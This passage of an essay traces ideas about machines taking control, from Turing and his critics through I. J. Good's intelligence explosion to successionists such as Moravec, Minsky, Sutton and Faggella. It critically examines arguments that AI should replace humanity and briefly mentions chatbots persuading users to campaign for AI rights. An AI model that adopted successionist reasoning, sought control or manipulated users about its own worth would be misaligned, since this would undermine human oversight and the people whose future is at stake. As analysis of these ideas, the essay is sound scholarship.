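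Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, cites Turing's mother, Sara. In her 1959 biography of her son, she recalled that he read some fiction in his late teens and was particularly fond of Dickens's *The Pickwick Papers* and of *Erewhon*, which she thought "possibly set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine". Her memory of what he liked to read is good evidence, but her guess about its effect is weaker. She hedged it with "possibly", and it may have come from his "Heretical Theory" talk, which she printed in the same book and in which he cited the novel when discussing intelligent machines.

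Turing also had a friend who was an expert on Butler, Nicholas Furbank, who published a short study of Butler in 1948 and later became Turing's literary executor. Gonçalves reports that the two men first met at the end of summer 1948. Turing had lectured on machines replacing their masters more than a year earlier, so Furbank may have renewed his interest in Butler but did not introduce him to the idea.

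### The critics of 1949 to 1952

Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, attacked the idea of thinking machines in a lecture on 9 June 1949. He would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Gonçalves points out that Jefferson also had political worries. Jefferson said that the idea lent itself to dogmas "inimical to man's happiness" and eroded religious beliefs that supported good conduct. When *The Times* asked Turing for a reply, he said that machines might eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms in any field. He would not even rule out sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet.

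Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk at Downside Abbey, responded in a letter to *The Times*. He urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme, and wrote that even Marxists would have to guard themselves, like Butler's Erewhonians, "against the possible hostility of the machines". Trethowan publicly connected Turing with *Erewhon* before Turing made either of his own references to the novel. Turing may have been thinking of Trethowan when he said in his "Heretical Theory" talk that anyone building thinking machines would meet great opposition unless religious toleration had advanced a long way since Galileo's time.

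In 1952 Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Manchester, published a reply to Turing's 1950 article. He objected to using the word "thinking" for machines and proposed Čapek's word "robot" for a device that imitates what people do without duplicating what goes on inside them. He also complained of the "Frankenstein nature of the machine-mind".

Jefferson and Mays objected to the claim that machines could think, but their objections barely affect the forecast of control, because a machine might outwit people without feeling anything, as the machines in Eliot's chapter do. Turing answered Jefferson that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, the same is true of other people. People usually avoid the problem through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day,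 and he doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a string of sensible answers as a trick. He granted that consciousness was mysterious but saw no need to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines could think. That may be right, but anyone who wants to know whether a world run by machines would be worth having still needs to answer Eliot's question of whether the machines would feel anything.

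### Was he joking?

The *British Medical Journal* remarked in 1949 that Turing probably did not mean the line about sonnets to be taken too seriously. A 2018 Oxford University Press blog post similarly treats the line as a joke mocking utopian hopes for computers, and adds that Turing satirised the dystopian fears too. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the 1950 article aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. But Gandy also called the article propaganda, which Turing wrote to persuade people that computers were capable of intelligent behaviour, so he evidently believed what he was saying even though he enjoyed saying it.

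Copeland calls the vision of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff", but he goes straight on to say that the images reveal Turing's "profound grasp" of what the universal machine could do, at a time when the only computers were tiny. Gonçalves is therefore unfair to quote the first phrase and suggest that Copeland reads the remarks as childish comedy. Still, "comic-strip stuff" makes the idea sound like a flourish for the end of a radio talk, but Turing had raised some form of it in a lecture to mathematicians, a report to his employers and a philosophy journal before he took it to the BBC.

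*Mocking AI Panic* (Proudfoot, 2015) describes Turing's remarks as "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge". Proudfoot thinks that Turing, following Butler, was making fun of the fear of machines, and that he seemed almost to welcome a humiliating lesson for the human race. Turing does mock in his remarks about the transmigration of souls and about the pig and the rat, but he was mocking people who refuse to consider the possibility, and he told his radio audience that the danger "is certainly something which can give us anxiety". Proudfoot also combines the date from one talk with the prediction of control from the other, which makes Turing appear to forecast machine rule within a thousand years. Butler said that his target was the misuse of analogy, whereas she assumes that he was ridiculing opponents of machinery.

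Andrew Hodges, whose biography of Turing appeared in 1983, took a harsher view. He agreed with Jefferson that there was something of the poet Shelley in Turing, but also saw a Frankenstein, with "the proud irresponsibility of pure science". The charge has some force, because Turing spoke of a danger and proposed nothing to prevent it. But he did not hide the danger. He wrote in 1950 that concealing his beliefs would serve no useful purpose, and then he broadcast them. He also hoped that nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, which he compared to artificial flowers. Gonçalves adds that Frankenstein's failing was to abandon his creature, whereas Turing wanted to educate his. The distinction is fair, but a good education would not guarantee that the machine stayed under its teacher's control.

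Gonçalves reads the remarks as utopian satire. On his account, Turing was mocking intellectuals who guard their power, and hoped that machines educated by ordinary individuals would surpass them and spread power more evenly. The first half of this reading is well supported, since intellectuals with something to lose appear in the texts of 1947, 1948 and 1950 and in the "Heretical Theory" talk. There is much less evidence for the hope. Turing nowhere says that machines would distribute power, and machines that "take control" sound more like new masters. He also said that people would feel humbled "as a species", which includes those with no privileges to defend. Gonçalves finds further support in Turing's remark that certain things are "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams", which he applies to a long list of human abilities such as kindness and falling in love. In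 Turing's article, the remark refers to the preceding sentence, which is about machines modifying their own programmes.

None of these readings implies that Turing endorsed machine rule. He predicted that machines would take control if thinking machines were possible, and he believed they were. He did not predict that machines would replace people, since the people in his talk are still alive and trying to keep up with them. He came closest to a warning when he called the prospect of machine control a danger, but unlike Butler's Erewhonian author, he never asked anyone to stop developing machines. He openly hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", but he gave no sign of wanting people to lose. He also thought that trying to build a thinking machine would teach people how they themselves think.

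### When the talks reached print

While Turing was alive, few people could have read his prediction that machines would take control. He published the 1950 article in the journal *Mind*, but the 1948 report and both 1951 talks came out only after his death in 1954. The report appeared in 1968. The "Heretical Theory" talk first appeared, with some errors, in his mother's 1959 biography of him. *Philosophia Mathematica* printed the talk in 1996, and Copeland published a corrected text in 1999, together with the first printing of "Can Digital Computers Think?".

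The size of the original audience is uncertain too. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* notes that no recording survives of the May broadcast or the 1952 discussion, and describes the "Heretical Theory" simply as another lecture of 1951. Colleagues such as I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, could have heard the idea from him in conversation. Before 1959, other readers would have found Turing's citation of Butler only in the bibliography of the 1950 article, with the wrong date.

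## What did Good's intelligence explosion change, and who now welcomes replacement?

Turing expected machines to surpass people quickly, but he said little about what would drive this. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with him at Bletchley Park, supplied a mechanism. They had discussed intelligent machines and an automatic chess player there, as Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on the dangers of AI. Good published his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963.

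### The argument of 1965

Good's argument takes up only a few lines of a long paper about memory and meaning. It can be set out in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
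4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good's conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that each improvement makes the next one feasible. Designers may find the easy improvements first and face harder problems afterwards. If each redesign yields half the gain of the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first, and intelligence levels off. For an explosion, each machine's extra ability has to outweigh the extra difficulty of designing the next. Good may have been right that it would, but his "unquestionably" was too strong.

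Good came closest to defending this premise in his reply to B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably get an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, but he gave no calculation to support the figure.

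Good's explosion differs from Butler's evolution of machines chiefly in who improves the machines. In Butler's account, people selected machines by using them, a slow process that kept the machines serving people. Turing's experimenter worked faster but was still a person. In Good's scheme, people improve the machines only until the first ultraintelligent one exists. After that the machines design one another, and Good asks, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" The argument that people will get machines that suit them, as breeders get sheep that do, therefore applies only to the first machine.

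Wright and Campbell had already written fiction in which machines design their own successors, and Good thought it curious that people seldom made the point outside science fiction. He mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and replied that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Neither Butler nor Turing appears in Good's list of references. On the explosion, he cited three of his own earlier pieces, the oldest a book review from 1951, the year of Turing's talks. In a 1996 interview cited by Barrat, Good said that studying artificial neural networks had led him to write the paper. His conversations with Turing may still have influenced him. He expected to teach his machine like a child, through positive and negative reinforcement, much like Turing's plan for a child machine.

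*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, places Good next to Turing and describes the intelligence explosion as a mechanism by which machine intelligence could rapidly lead to a dangerous machine takeover. The mechanism explains the speed of the change but not why very intelligent machines would want to take over.

### "Docile enough"

Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

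In 1965 Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is nearly circular, because people could trust the machine's instructions only if they already had good reason to think it was on their side. Good did not say how they would find that out.

Good nevertheless wanted people to build the machine. His paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." To estimate its value, he started with another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". Because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he suggested a value of a "megakeynes",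 or a million Keyneses. He then raised the opposite possibility, that the human race would become redundant. Good therefore endorsed the machine as a means of human survival, and he counted replacement among the ways the project could turn out badly.

Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, and by then he had changed his mind about the machine's effect. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Leslie Pendleton, his longtime assistant, later gave Barrat a copy. Writing about himself in the third person, Good recalled his opening sentence about the survival of man, which he had written during the Cold War, and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He wrote that because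 of international competition "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he called people "lemmings".

Barrat calls this a U-turn, which is fair for the opening sentence but less so for Good's views as a whole, since he had mentioned extermination in 1959 and redundancy in 1965. He changed his view of how likely those outcomes were. His reason is close to the one Butler gave his Erewhonian author, that whoever fails to improve his machines falls behind his rivals. Good applied this reasoning to nations, and he did not welcome the result.

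### Machines as children

Ten years before Good wrote that biography, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec is an early figure in what people now call successionism, the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place.

Hans Moravec's forecast is about ability. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he drew "a loose parallel" between robots and animal evolution. He compared industrial machinery without computers to single-celled organisms, and the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates. He predicted that a thousandfold increase in computer power during the 1990s would make reptile-like machines possible, and that the next half century would bring robots that learned like mammals. In *Rise of the Robots* (2008), an article for Scientific American, he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence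 by 2050. The parallel describes what robots can do at each stage, but it doesn't explain why the stages should come in that order.

Moravec welcomes the outcome because he sees the machines as our descendants. In a passage quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025), he says he is less alarmed than many people because he considers the machines "our progeny", made in humanity's image, "ourselves in more potent form". Campbell's Roal had consoled himself in the same way in 1932. But people are usually content for their children to outlive them because they expect the children to feel and care about much the same things. Machines made by humans might have none of those feelings or concerns.

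Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up Moravec's phrase. *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994) began with the limits of the human body and brain, much as Bernal had. Minsky cited a review of memory experiments in which nobody could learn more than about two bits of information per second for long. At that rate, a person studying twelve hours a day for a century would take in about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. He expected people to replace worn-out organs and eventually every part of the brain, and so become machines. He saw little sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them".

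Minsky also imagined people building new minds from scratch, which might think a million times faster than humans. Someone who replaces her brain a little at a time may have good reason to think that she survives, but she has no such reason when an engineer builds a separate machine. Minsky's term "mind-children" covers both cases, so the association with gradual replacement makes building separate machines sound less threatening than it is.

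Marvin Minsky answered the question in his title, "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", with "Yes, but they will be our children." His second reason was that humans owe their minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that "our job" is to make sure this work does not end in "meaningless waste". Kulveit draws the opposite conclusion from almost the same premise, arguing that generations of people struggled to get humanity this far and that extinction would betray them. A debt to the past can't settle whether machines should replace us unless we already know whether they would carry on what was valuable in it.

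Minsky did not share Eliot's worry that the successors might feel nothing. He dismissed arguments that machines lack consciousness as appeals to a "magical spark that has no detectable properties", and said that anyone who saw a machine get itself unstuck as people do would think it was conscious. But Eliot had granted that the machines' outward behaviour might be perfect, and had asked whether they would feel anything. Minsky's article credits Moravec but does not mention Butler or Good, and Turing's name appears only in the title of a novel Minsky had co-written.

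### Sutton and the next stage of the universe

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward, has defended succession in public since 2023. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 340*, summed up his talk "AI Succession" as "Us THEN The Machines". At a conference the same year he argued that people may one day need to give advanced AI autonomy, according to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*

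Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview why he thought succession was inevitable. He argued that no government speaks for all of humanity, so there is no agreement about how to run the world. He said researchers would eventually work out how intelligence works and wouldn't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings would gain resources and power. He concluded that either AI or humans augmented by AI would succeed present-day people.

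Sutton's claim about power supplies the step from cleverness to control that is missing from Turing's talk, but he asserted it without much argument. Human dominance over other animals supports him, but the cleverest people do not generally rule the rest, and a machine with no wish for power might not seek it. His conclusion also fits a future like Bernal's, in which people change themselves and no separate race of machines takes over.

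Sutton then gave separate reasons to be pleased. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building intelligence would be a great success in that effort. It would also begin a fourth great stage from "the point of view of the universe", after stars, planets and life. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas AI systems are designed and will be able to design others. He said it is "our choice" whether to regard them as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. He did not mention Butler, Turing or Good in explaining any of this.

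His contrast between copying and understanding is doubtful. Turing had said that a learning machine's teacher would often know very little about what went on inside it. Patel objected that people do not fully understand the AI systems that might gain this power. If machines then designed their successors by principles that nobody could guess, as Good expected, people would understand even less.

A more serious problem is the inference that AI succession is good because it comes next. Sutton makes this inference in a single sentence of the abstract for *The future of AI*, a talk of 10 February 2026. He wrote that people can view AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", and that in that case they should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But the Sun will inevitably burn out, and that is no reason to be proud of it. Inevitability might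 be a reason not to waste effort on resistance, but Sutton told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, so people can still influence a great deal even if he is right that it must come.

Calling AI the next stage of evolution gives no reason to welcome it, because natural selection spreads whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it makes anyone's life better. Minsky's article describes a Mediterranean octopus that stops eating after spawning and starves, although it will eat again and live twice as long if someone removes a certain gland. Minsky suggested that evolution may favour offspring that do not have to compete with living parents. An octopus that could think about this would have no reason to approve of it merely because evolution had produced it. Deliberate design could do better than natural selection, but the case for AI successors would then rest on the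 designers' aims and skill, not on the successors' place in a sequence of cosmic stages.

Patel also pressed Sutton on descent. The Nazis were human, he said, and people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the world as it is, that he considers the current situation "pretty bad", and that people should not feel entitled to the future just because they were here first. These points may be true, but they only support openness to change in general. As Patel pointed out, the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and he would want to know which kind this would be.

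### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market-research company, requires that humanity's successor be worthy, a condition that Moravec and Sutton do not set. His podcast series on the "worthy successor", which includes *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*, is about which posthuman intelligences would "deserve to steer the future". In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the symposium.

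Faggella asked the audience to consider that consciousness may be the rarest and most valuable thing in the universe, because experience and moral worth depend on it. He compared it to a flame that humanity carries now but that something else might carry better. He thought that if AI could spread consciousness much further, and experience bliss that people cannot imagine, people should perhaps let it. The alternative, he said, was to tie all moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes".

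This argument doesn't depend on a forecast, since it concerns what people should do if a worthy successor becomes possible. Its premise is that the successor would have greater value. Faggella at least requires the successor to be conscious, so Eliot's silent planet would not qualify. A researcher from a major AI company, who sat beside the Vox reporter afterwards, set a lower standard, which machines that felt nothing could meet. He said it was fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

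Vox's reporter objects to talk of a more valuable species by asking, "more valuable to whom?" She argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Faggella could answer that conscious machines would be valuable to themselves too, and that there might be many more of them. But even if a world full of blissful machines contained more value than the present one, it would not follow that anyone may end existing lives to create it. Most people would reject that reasoning if it were used to justify replacing one human population with a happier one. In his argument, Faggella also doesn't explain why the machines could not spread consciousness through the universe while humans kept living on Earth.

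Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and concludes that the view is not fringe. Attendance is weak evidence for that, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, also attended and told the room that he wanted AI to remain a tool. The related views that prominent technologists have expressed are better evidence. According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for opposing a takeover by digital minds. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "effective accelerationism" movement in 2022, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

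### Does successionism spread because it is comforting?

Kulveit's explanation for this growth does not depend on whether successionism is true. Most people who work on advancing AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they also want to think of themselves as good. This conflict can cause discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Kulveit argues that ideas which relieve this discomfort tend to spread, and that successionism relieves it very well because it presents a possible catastrophe as a noble achievement and the people building AI as heroes. It also comforts people who are sad about becoming obsolete or afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history.

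The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit presents no survey or experiment to support it, and one could tell a similar story about many other beliefs. A pessimist about AI might enjoy feeling that he knows a terrible secret. The explanation also cannot account for the idea's origin, since Campbell's Roal approved of humanity's end in 1932, before anyone had built an electronic computer. At most, the need for comfort helps to explain why the idea appeals to AI developers now. Kulveit recognises that a comforting belief may still be true, so he adds some direct objections to the idea in an appendix.

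One objection is that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as though they had shown that the likely form will be good. Faggella's condition guards against this only if people can tell whether an AI meets it. Kulveit observes that some chatbots have already persuaded users to campaign for AI rights, despite having made little progress in moral philosophy, so a machine might convince people of its worth simply by being persuasive.

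His objection about consent also applies to Sutton. Kulveit writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about replacement are force and trickery. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary and called this "a very important point". But his argument that succession is inevitable doesn't depend on anyone's consent, and it starts from the fact that humanity cannot agree.
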